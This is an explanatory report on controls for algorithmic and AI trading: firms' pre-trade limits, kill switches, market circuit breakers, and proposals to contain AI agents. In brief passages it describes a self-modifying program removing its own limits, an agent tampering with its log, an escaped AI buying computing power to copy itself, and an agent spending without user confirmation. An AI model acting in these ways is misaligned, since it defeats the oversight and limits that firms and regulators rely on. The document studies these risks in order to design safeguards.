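Most of the checks that trading firms use appear in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which sets the EU's standards for algorithmic trading. The UK kept a version of these standards after it left the EU.

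Suppose a program sends an order to buy 500 shares that trade at $10. A price collar blocks the order if its price, say $12, is too far from the market price. Two more checks block orders that are too large in value or in number of shares. Firms need both, because 50,000 shares may be worth $5,000 or $5 million. A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the program can send. A throttle switches a strategy off after it has run a set number of times, and a designated member of staff must turn it back on.

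Position limits restrict how much the firm may hold, and loss limits stop a program once it has lost a set amount. A position limit should count orders as soon as the firm sends them. Otherwise a program with 200 orders waiting at the exchange could appear to hold nothing until all 200 traded at once. A loss limit takes effect only after the firm has lost money, and a sudden price jump may take the loss well past the limit.

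Large orders usually reach the exchange in pieces, each of which may be small enough to pass the firm's checks. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore tells firms to check the original order, each piece, and the running total. (ESMA is the EU's financial markets regulator, and its briefing is not binding.) The check on the running total is meant to catch a program that keeps sending pieces after it has filled the order, as Knight Capital's did.

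ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader and ask for confirmation. It recommends requiring a deliberate action to dismiss a warning, such as typing the order again. This makes sense for people, but a program can retype an order in a microsecond. When a program places the orders, a warning is useful only if it reaches a person who can stop the program.

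Under the EU standards, alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The trader in charge of the program and a risk team that doesn't report to that trader must both monitor its trading in real time. ESMA doesn't regard the head of a trading desk as independent of its traders, and it thinks an IT department lacks the power to challenge the traders. The people with a kill switch should likewise be able to use it without asking someone whose bonus depends on the program.

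The kill switch must be able to cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also be able to tell which program sent each order, so that it can stop one program and leave the others running. If a program modifies itself, recording its version would also help, because the version that placed an order may no longer exist a few hours later.

### Fifteen seconds

Suppose a faulty program sends 50 orders a second, each for up to $1 million of shares. An alert comes after five seconds, and someone takes another ten to decide to use the kill switch and trigger it, which would be a very fast response. By then the program has sent 750 orders, worth up to $750 million in total.

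The program could reach a $100 million position limit in two seconds, but the firm's exposure would then stay there whether its staff took 15 seconds or an hour to stop the program. If the shares then fell by 5%, the firm would lose $5 million, compared with $37.5 million if the program had bought for 15 seconds without a limit.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the main US rule on such controls, contains a similar calculation. A program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, produces 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. Each order is worth only $6,000, so a limit on order size would not stop the program.

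The firm also has to decide how to measure its positions against the limit. Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales totaled $6.65 billion but differed by only about $350 million, so a limit on the difference would have missed most of the exposure. Limits on individual programs can also fail. If an AI system writes 30 strategies and each may hold $100 million, the firm could end up with $3 billion of the same shares, so it also needs a limit on its total holdings.

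### What a position limit misses

The controls are useful against different faults.

| Control | One order far too large | Buying without stopping | Buying and selling repeatedly at a small loss | Decoy orders that never trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order size limit | Stops it | Misses small orders | Misses small orders | Misses small orders |
| Message limit or throttle | Misses it | Slows or stops it | Slows or stops it | Slows or stops it |
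| Position limit | Stops it if it exceeds the limit | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Loss limit | Acts after the loss | Acts after a loss | Acts after a loss | Misses it if the firm profits |

Suppose the program buys $1 million of shares and sells them a moment later for 0.02% less. It loses $200 each time, and at 50 orders a second it can do this 25 times a second. It would lose $300,000 a minute without ever holding more than $1 million of shares. A loss limit of $5 million would stop it after about 17 minutes, while a well-chosen throttle could stop it much sooner.

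These limits give less protection to people outside the firm. A program that makes money by misleading other traders won't reach its loss limit, and a decoy order that it cancels before it is filled adds nothing to its holdings. A position limit can still restrict manipulation that requires a lot of capital. A $100 million limit would have ruled out the $525 million of purchases in SEBI's case against Jane Street, but it would still be high enough to let a program manipulate a share with a daily volume of $1 million.

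Firms look for manipulation with separate surveillance software, which searches their orders and trades for suspicious patterns. The EU standards require it to be able to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people do part of the work. So a program could mislead other traders for a whole day before anyone at the firm had to look into it.

### What the rules require

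The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers with access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, a practice called naked access. Brokers must now block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. They must also limit who can use their trading systems, send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately, and review their controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

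The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, so it can't rely on a customer's promise to be careful. According to the National Law Review, the SEC's staff said in 2014 that a broker could hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that was also a broker, but only if the customer was better placed to run them and wasn't trading for its own account. The SEC also said that an outside company may adjust the controls on the broker's behalf only if it gets specific instructions each time.

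The rule separates the broker's controls from its customers more clearly than from the broker's own AI. If a broker let its trading program raise its own limits, the broker could argue that it still had exclusive control of the limits because it owned the program. The SEC might well reject this argument, because a limit doesn't constrain a program that can raise it. It would be safer to treat the program like an outside company and require a person to approve every change to the limits.

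These controls cost little compared with reading code. In 2010 the SEC estimated that a broker without any system would need about 720 hours of work to build one, plus roughly $100,000 of hardware and software. In 720 hours, people who read 300 lines an hour could cover 216,000 lines, which the firm that writes 20,000 lines a day would produce in about eleven days. The SEC's estimate is old and came from discussions with the industry, but the controls would probably be worth the money to a large trading firm even at ten times the cost.

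The EU standards go further on testing than the US rule. Before releasing a trading program, a firm must test it away from the live system and limit the number of assets it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the exchanges it uses. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. Once a year, the firm must assess all its trading programs and controls. It must also test whether they can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

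A firm can do all of this without reading the code line by line. But its compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the programs work, and ESMA interprets this as requiring the firm to be able to explain how AI affects the programs' decisions. A firm would find that difficult if its program rewrote itself and nobody read the new code, even if every limit worked. The EU's AI Act adds little here for now. According to ESMA, trading algorithms that use AI are not among the high-risk systems that face the Act's strictest duties.

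### A program that changes every hour

The EU standards require new tests and a person's approval before any substantial update. ESMA treats a modification as substantial if it may alter a program's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. It says firms should consider testing again after, for example, retraining a machine learning component.

A program that changes every hour of an eight-hour trading day goes through about 2,000 versions a year. If each counts as a substantial update, somebody has to approve all 2,000. The firm must also record which person made each change, and it isn't obvious whose name to enter when the program changed itself. If the tests take three hours, the firm can test several versions at once on different machines, but each version will be three hours old before it starts to trade, which removes much of the benefit of changing every hour.

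Approval need not take long, because the standards let the depth of a review depend on the size of the change. Someone might spend ten minutes reading a page of test results for each version, which would add up to 80 minutes a day. That is feasible, but after a few hundred successful versions the person may approve the next one without reading the results.

A firm could instead seek approval for a range of versions. For example, if the firm lets the moving-average program use any two different periods from 2 to 60 days, there are 1,711 possible pairs. The firm could test them all and let the program switch between them freely. This is a sensible way to control refitting, but it doesn't work for a program that writes new rules, because nobody can list the new rules in advance.

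Small changes can also add up. Suppose a firm doesn't test changes of less than 2%, and its program raises the usual order size by 1% every hour. No single change reaches the threshold, but after 70 of them, or about nine trading days, the orders are twice as large. ESMA warns about this. The firm can prevent it by comparing each version with the last one it fully tested, not just the previous one.

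ESMA advises firms to write hard limits into the trading algorithm itself where possible, so that no order above the limit can be entered. This stops traders from raising the limit of a fixed program on a busy day, but it is risky if the program rewrites itself. The limit is then part of the code that the search loop rewrites, and the loop may remove it because limits usually reduce profit. A firm can keep the inner limit as long as it has another one outside the program.

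People most need to read the code of that outer check. If it has 3,000 lines, the ten reviewers, who together can cover 6,000 lines a day, could finish it in half a day. They would rarely have to review it again, because the check doesn't need to change when the trading strategy does.

### How well firms comply

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that failed a check could not leave the firm. Most had a clear definition of a material change, and some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small.

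The weaknesses in some firms' controls would matter more for a firm with a self-modifying program. Some firms had out-of-date policies for testing and releasing algorithms, or had not written down what counted as a material change. Some used simulations that were too simple or covered too few market conditions. Others didn't properly understand how suppliers had developed the algorithms they used, and some compliance teams knew too little to challenge the traders. The FCA required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

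The FCA based its review on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents and meetings, so it is better evidence that the controls exist than that they would work in a crash. ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024 and reached a slightly less favourable conclusion. Most firms had such controls, but practices differed and were not always robust.

ESMA began that work because of a crash in Nordic share prices in May 2022, which a bank's trading limits had failed to prevent. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion in pieces before the trader cancelled the order. The trader could dismiss the warnings that appeared on the screen without reading them all, and no hard block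 rejected the whole order. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024.

Firms still have trouble with soft blocks. The exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities (USA) $85,000, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. Until July 2025, the firm had no proper system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of these blocks.

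FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* gives more detail on what appears to be the same settlement. For shares above $50, the firm's price check allowed a gap of 5%, although the exchange's guideline for clearly mistaken trades was 3%. A predecessor firm had also failed to apply the price check to orders that customers amended electronically, so a customer could have entered a sensible price and then changed it to an absurd one. A program that tries thousands of variations could find such a flaw by accident.

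US regulators have also acted against firms with weak surveillance for manipulation. According to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions June 2026* (2026), Great Point Capital agreed in April to pay $250,000 over a system that FINRA considered poorly designed to detect orders that traders may not have meant to execute. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions* (2026) records that TradingBlock accepted a $210,000 fine in June, partly because its surveillance for manipulation didn't suit the risks of its business. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

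Fines of this size are unlikely to worry a large trading firm. It has a much stronger reason to prevent its own losses, because an error like Knight's would cost it more than a thousand times as much. When a program makes money by manipulating prices, the firm has no loss to prevent, and the main deterrent is the chance of a penalty. This suggests that firms will maintain their position limits better than their surveillance. The FCA's review is consistent with this, since every firm had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not invested enough in surveillance.

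### The cost of stopping

Using a kill switch can leave a trading firm exposed, because many firms hedge by holding one position to offset the risk of another. If someone uses the switch after a program has bought $50 million of shares but before it has sold the matching futures, a 2% fall in the shares costs the firm $1 million that the program would have avoided.

A hedge may also need constant adjustment. Suppose a firm has sold options that oblige it to deliver shares at a fixed price, so it loses money when the shares rise. To hedge, its program holds 1 million shares at a price of $100 and steadily buys more as the price rises, reaching 1.3 million at $105. If the firm stops the program at $100 and the price then rises to $105, the hedge is too small by an average of 150,000 shares during the rise. The firm loses about 150,000 × $5, or $750,000, even though the hedge was balanced when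 it stopped the program.

Such costs should affect how readily staff stop a program. In the earlier example, a needless stop cost $1 million, and stopping was justified if the chance of a fault was above about 1%. If a needless stop costs $10 million, that threshold rises to about 9%. The firm should calculate the threshold beforehand, since staff won't have time during an emergency.

Using separate programs for separate tasks can also make stopping cheaper. If one program looks for profits and another maintains the hedges, staff can stop the first and leave the second running. This is much harder if a single self-modifying program does both. Position limits should still allow orders that reduce the position, because a limit that blocks every order once the firm reaches it will also prevent the firm from selling.

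Selling everything automatically can deepen a crash, as it did in Wang and Saxena's simulations. But a firm that keeps its shares may go on losing money, so a rule that is better for the market can be worse for the firm.

The EU standards require firms to be able to shut down a trading program without causing disorderly trading. Firms must also have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. A firm could write a small program for this that can only reduce positions, at a limited pace, and have several people read its code. The standards require firms to review and test their arrangements once a year, but a program that changes every hour may hold different positions a month after the test. Staff would learn more from practising a shutdown with whatever positions the program holds that day.

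## Controls across the market

When a firm's own limits fail, other investors depend on controls that the firm doesn't run. Exchanges can stop trading or cancel trades, and brokers and clearing houses can demand more collateral from a trader. These controls work the same way whether or not anyone has read the trader's code. Regulators introduced many of them in response to a particular crisis, so they work better against some dangers than others.

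| Control | Effect on a crash | Effect on a dominant trader |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands on single shares | Stop sudden falls but not steady ones | Limit how fast it can move a price |
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Pause a very large fall | Almost none |
| Cancelling trades | Undoes the worst prices afterwards | Removes profit made at absurd prices |
| Position limits | Little, unless one trader does most of the selling | Strong, in markets that have them |
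| Margin | Limits debt beforehand, but can force sales during the crash | Strong if it borrows, weak if it doesn't |

### Price bands on single shares

US exchanges introduced price bands in 2013 in response to the May 2010 crash. For a large company's shares, the bands prevent trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95. If the lowest offer to sell stays at $95 for 15 seconds, trading in the shares stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction. The bands are wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares. Under this rule, Accenture's shares could not have dropped to a cent in three minutes.

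A steady fall can stay within the bands because the average follows the price down. A program that pushed a share down by 1% a minute, as in the earlier example, would keep it only about 2.5% below its five-minute average and never cause a pause.

The bands had a hard test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after Chinese shares fell heavily. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and funds. More than 80% of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one. Market makers normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its shares by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this safely if some of the shares have stopped trading, or if the fund might stop trading before they complete both trades. One Vanguard fund of consumer companies fell by about 32% while the shares it held fell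 by only 9%.

The halts could also delay the recovery. If a fund reopened far too low, the new price band was centred on that low price, so a quick return to the right level set off another halt. But shares and funds with disorderly prices are the ones most likely to halt, so the number of halts alone doesn't prove that they made things worse. Exchanges later changed their reopening auctions to give buyers and sellers more time to find a price.

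### Market-wide halts

In October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% in one day, and the following year US exchanges adopted circuit breakers for the whole market. Under the current version, all trading in US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. These two pauses don't apply after 3:25 pm. At 20%, trading ends for the day. The crash of May 2010 didn't trigger the looser thresholds then in force, but it would have triggered today's 7% pause.

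The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. The halt came within six minutes of the opening on 9 and 12 March, about one second after it on 16 March, and in the early afternoon on 18 March. The pauses did not end the selling on the first three days, when the index closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%. On 18 March it recovered slightly after the halt and closed down 5.2%.

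A working group of the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were assessing their own rule, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it. Still, a pause gives people time to raise cash, check their systems and decide whether to buy, which they couldn't do in the half-second falls of 2010.

The prospect of a halt can encourage selling. An investor who must raise cash by the afternoon can wait when the market is down 3%, but at 6.8% she may sell at once in case trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing derived it from a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they sell as the market nears the threshold. Their selling lowers prices, makes them more volatile, and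 makes a halt more likely.

This may have happened in China in January 2016, when a new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market hit both thresholds on the rule's first day and again three days later, within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so the US version, with a gap of six, is probably less prone to such a rush.

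AI traders could strengthen the magnet effect. A program can calculate at every moment how close the index is to a 7% fall, and a learning program might learn that selling at a 6% fall is profitable. If many programs learned this, the rush to sell would begin earlier.

### Cancelled trades

Exchanges cancel trades only when the price was clearly a mistake, so a firm can't count on them to undo its error. After Knight's failure, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, those whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight had to keep the rest of its trades. The rule protected other investors from the most extreme prices but left Knight with the loss, which gives firms a good reason to maintain their own controls.

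The London Metal Exchange went much further in March 2022, when it suspended nickel trading and cancelled about $12 billion of trades made the same day. The price of nickel had more than doubled in a few hours and briefly passed $100,000 a tonne. Tsingshan, a Chinese producer, had made a huge bet on lower prices, much of it through private bank contracts that the exchange couldn't see. The exchange said that members would otherwise have faced margin calls of almost $20 billion and that several might have failed.

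Sellers who had traded at the high prices lost their profits. Jane Street and the hedge fund Elliott sued, but English courts upheld the exchange's decision. The cancellation probably prevented failures among the exchange's members. It also gave traders a reason not to sell into the next price spike, even though such selling helps to end a spike, because the exchange might cancel their trades.

### Position limits and margin

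Position limits are the most direct restraint on a dominant trader. In the period before delivery, one trader generally can't hold contracts for more than a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply in the main US commodity futures, including silver. Businesses that are hedging can get exemptions. The limits make a corner like the Hunts' much harder, but they don't cover the metal itself, which a rich trader can still buy and store.

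The US has no equivalent cap on shares. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a company must disclose the stake, which mostly serves to warn others.

Regulators can add limits where they see a problem. In 2025, after its order against Jane Street, SEBI set a cap of 50 billion rupees (about $570 million) on the net bet that one trader may hold on an index through futures and options during the day. The cap is less than a sixth of the bet in SEBI's main example.

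A cap on each trader does little against many traders who react alike. If a thousand programs each hold a tenth of one percent of the market and all sell at once, none of them is near its cap.

Margin requirements limit how much a trader can borrow. If a broker demands 20% of the value of a position, a trader with $1 billion can hold $5 billion of shares. But brokers and clearing houses tend to protect themselves by raising margin when prices become volatile, which is when borrowers can least afford it. If the shares fall by 4%, the trader has $4.8 billion of shares, of which $800 million is its own money. At 20%, it can keep $4 billion of shares and must sell $800 million. If the broker raises the requirement to 25%, the trader can keep only $3.2 billion and must sell $1.6 billion, twice as much.

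To avoid this, a clearing house can demand more margin in quiet times so that it has less need to raise margin in a crisis. That would make trading more expensive every day, and it wouldn't restrain an AI trader that had grown rich enough to stop borrowing.

### Breeden's market-wide kill switch

Price bands and circuit breakers respond to prices and don't distinguish between kinds of trader. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England asked in June 2026 whether AI requires more than these controls. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for every action "is unlikely to be realistic". A firm whose program sends 50 orders a second would need 500 people to approve them if each approval took ten seconds.

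Regulators have mostly asked whether each firm uses its models well. Breeden thinks they must also ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do together. She thinks herding by agents could do more harm if their objectives have drifted. She suggested studying whether those objectives could include public policy goals. She also suggested studying whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

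She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a design. News reports made the idea sound more advanced. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. The Bank's position had changed somewhat. In her 2024 speech *Engaging with the machine*, Breeden said the Bank was not yet at the point of changing its "tech-agnostic" approach, which applies the same rules whatever technology a firm uses. By April 2026, in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, she told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was keeping that approach under review.

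Circuit breakers can already stop the whole market after a large fall, so a new switch would be useful only if it acted earlier or stopped just the AI systems.

A switch that stops only AI systems needs a way to recognise their orders. EU firms must already record which algorithm was responsible for an order, but this doesn't show whether the algorithm uses AI. A language model wrote the strategies in *AlgoEvolve*, for example, but they run without one. If the switch covered every program that AI had helped to write, it might soon cover most of the market. Limiting it to orders that a model decides on during trading would miss some of the fastest programs.

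Even a label that perfectly identified AI trading could lead a regulator to the wrong decision. In a crash, AI systems might be placing orders to sell $400 million of shares a minute and buy $500 million, while everyone else places orders to sell $500 million and buy $300 million. Sell orders would exceed buy orders by $100 million a minute. If the regulator switched off the AI systems, the gap would double to $200 million. The regulator would have to know whether the systems were net buyers or net sellers, which could change within seconds.

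The signal is just as hard to choose, because prices can fall steeply for good reasons, as they did in March 2020. If markets had 100 very bad days in ten years and faulty AI caused one of them, a detector that catches 90% of AI meltdowns and gives a false alarm on 5% of the other bad days would go off about six times. About five of those alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if the switch pauses trading for 15 minutes, but not if it closes markets for a day or leaves thousands of firms with half-finished hedges.

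Someone also needs the authority to use the switch. A committee of officials would need minutes to decide, and a crash like the one in 2010 could be over by then. An automatic trigger would be fast enough, but traders who knew what would set it off might rush to sell first, and an attacker might set it off on purpose. The Bank of England has no authority over exchanges in New York or Chicago, so if it stopped trading only in London, sellers could turn to other markets. A pause that covers everyone and depends on prices avoids the need to identify which trades come from AI, which is a good reason to improve existing circuit breakers before building a separate switch for AI.

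### Cutting off an agent's money

Another proposal would restrict what agents can pay for. Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, set it out in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff give their own views. He argues that an AI system without access to money can't act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. With money, it could hire people, buy computing power to copy itself, or pay for advertising.

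Most payments pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which already have to block money laundering and enforce sanctions. Denton suggests that authorities could use the same firms to watch agents and, if necessary, cut them off. He lists five possible rules:

- registration of digital wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the software connections through which agents make payments
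- limits on what an agent may buy, or on how much it may spend
- reports of unusual payments by agents, with a way to refer them for further action
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny agents service in high-risk situations

Such rules would not affect people's own payments, and a government could relax them if the danger turned out to be smaller than it feared. Some banks have already begun to do something similar. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee discussed restrictions by financial institutions on third parties' automated access to customers' accounts.

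Agents could avoid the banks by using cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most suppliers and workers still want ordinary money, so authorities can watch the places where people exchange the two. That argument weakens as more sellers accept cryptocurrency directly, and some sellers of computing power, which an escaped AI would most want, already do.

The proposal also depends on distinguishing an agent's payments from a person's. An agent that uses its owner's bank account would look like the owner unless the bank had given it separate credentials. Denton expects the line between human and AI activity to blur, and he leaves open which authority should be in charge and who should pay when something goes wrong. In his example of an agent exceeding its authority, OpenAI's Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user to confirm.

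Cutting off payment access is a poor way to stop a trading program in an emergency. The program can keep sending orders after the cut-off, because payment for US shares is normally due a day after the trade. If the firm then couldn't pay for what the program had bought, the cut-off would cause a default. The proposal is much better suited to the catastrophic version of the scenario, in which an AI has to spend its trading profits on computers, labour or influence. A cap on spending could stop the AI at that point without disturbing the market.

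### Regulation AT

In November 2015 the CFTC, a US regulator, proposed Regulation AT (automated trading), which would have required more trading firms to register, apply pre-trade controls and test their algorithms. Firms would also have had to keep their source code in a repository that the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect without the subpoena they normally need.

Trading firms objected strongly, because their code is often the most valuable thing they own. They feared it might leak, or officials who had seen it might later work for a rival. The fear of leaks was reasonable. In 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its company filing system in 2016. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, argued that the proposal took away the protection that a subpoena gives property owners.

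In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would require its commissioners to approve each demand for code. This didn't satisfy the critics, and Giancarlo became head of the agency the next year. The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and later that year adopted three broad principles instead. These require futures exchanges to have rules against disruption from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to orders, and report significant disruptions.

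The withdrawal removed quick, routine access to code, but the CFTC can still demand code by subpoena during an investigation. Routine access might be of little use now. If a hundred firms each produced 20,000 lines a day, a regulator with a hundred expert reviewers, each covering 600 lines a day, could read only 3% of the total. The reviewers would also need to know each firm's older code to understand the new lines. If firms had to wait for the reviewers' approval before using new code, most changes would stop.

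Access is more useful after an accident, when investigators know which program and which hour to examine. A self-modifying program may have replaced the faulty version by then, so a rule requiring firms to keep every version would help even if nobody read most of them. Investigators could run the old version on the inputs it received that day and see whether it sent the same orders. This wouldn't always work for a program that consults a language model over the internet, because the supplier may have since changed or withdrawn the model.

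Records of behaviour would fill part of this gap. Besides the version of the program behind each order, a firm could record the data and instructions the program had received, its existing holdings, and whether it had come close to a limit. A record of the server and software version behind each order might have led Knight's staff to the faulty server within minutes. Regulators can search such records automatically for sudden changes in behaviour or for programs that sell together, which they can't easily do with the code of a hundred different firms.

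The trading program must not write these records, because it could tamper with them, as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its log. The separate computer that runs the pre-trade controls is a better place to keep them.

Existing records also have gaps. After the 2010 crash, the SEC ordered a consolidated audit trail of US share and options orders, but it doesn't cover futures, where the crash began. Records can show that a program sold when a certain headline appeared, but perhaps not what it would do in a situation that hasn't happened yet. Reading the code, or testing it on invented prices and news, could reveal that.

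### Official policy at the end of 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. Its 12 practices range from the duties of a firm's board to testing and monitoring. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that, under the guidance, the level of human oversight depends on how important and risky a use is, how autonomous and complex the system is, and how well people can explain how it works. If a system is hard to explain, the FSB advises firms to consider using a more explainable one or adding controls to compensate.

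The FSB also wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. This fits Breeden's view that people can't approve everything. A trading firm might let a program place ordinary orders on its own but require approval before it enters a new market, exceeds a position limit or sends money outside the firm.

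The final version dropped the June draft's recommendation that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It warns instead that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also reports the FSB's view that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm that approved only the agent's code would miss these changes.

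The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that the FSB's decisions are not binding, so these practices have no legal force of their own. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend the draft as an international standard or develop it for the risks of the most advanced AI models. National regulators could punish a firm for ignoring the practices only after turning them into rules.

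British policy relies mainly on existing law. In January the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden rejected this description in her April letter. The committee had asked for AI-specific stress tests, and she answered that the Bank was studying AI scenarios to inform its wider stress testing.

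According to Legal 500, the FCA told the same committee in October that it was not asking for new powers. Later that month, the FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses could be especially informative because they show which controls are under strain before a large loss. Knight's $7.5 million accident in 2011 revealed weaknesses that other firms might have wanted to know about. Much depends on how a near miss is defined, since a firm whose program hits a limit every day could send the regulator more reports than it can handle, or may send none if it sees nothing unusual in this.

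The FCA also plans to work with other regulators, financial firms and AI companies on a framework for agents that covers their identity, the authority their owners have given them, and who is accountable for what they do. If the framework leads to reliable labels for agents, it would help with Denton's proposal and one of the problems of a market-wide kill switch.

The United States has relied more on rules that predate modern AI. In December 2024 CFTC staff reminded firms that existing duties apply when they use AI. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and investment advisers to address conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology. That proposal concerned the treatment of customers, so it would have done little to prevent a crash. Brokers' pre-trade controls and the circuit breakers still apply whatever technology a trader uses.

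The European Union has more detailed rules for trading algorithms, but no single circuit breaker for all its markets, since each exchange sets its own thresholds. The EU has gone further than Britain in overseeing suppliers that many financial firms share. In November 2025 its authorities named 19 technology companies whose services to the sector they would oversee directly, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain has similar powers, and the Treasury Committee wanted the government to apply them to major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. When Breeden replied in April, the government had not designated any company.
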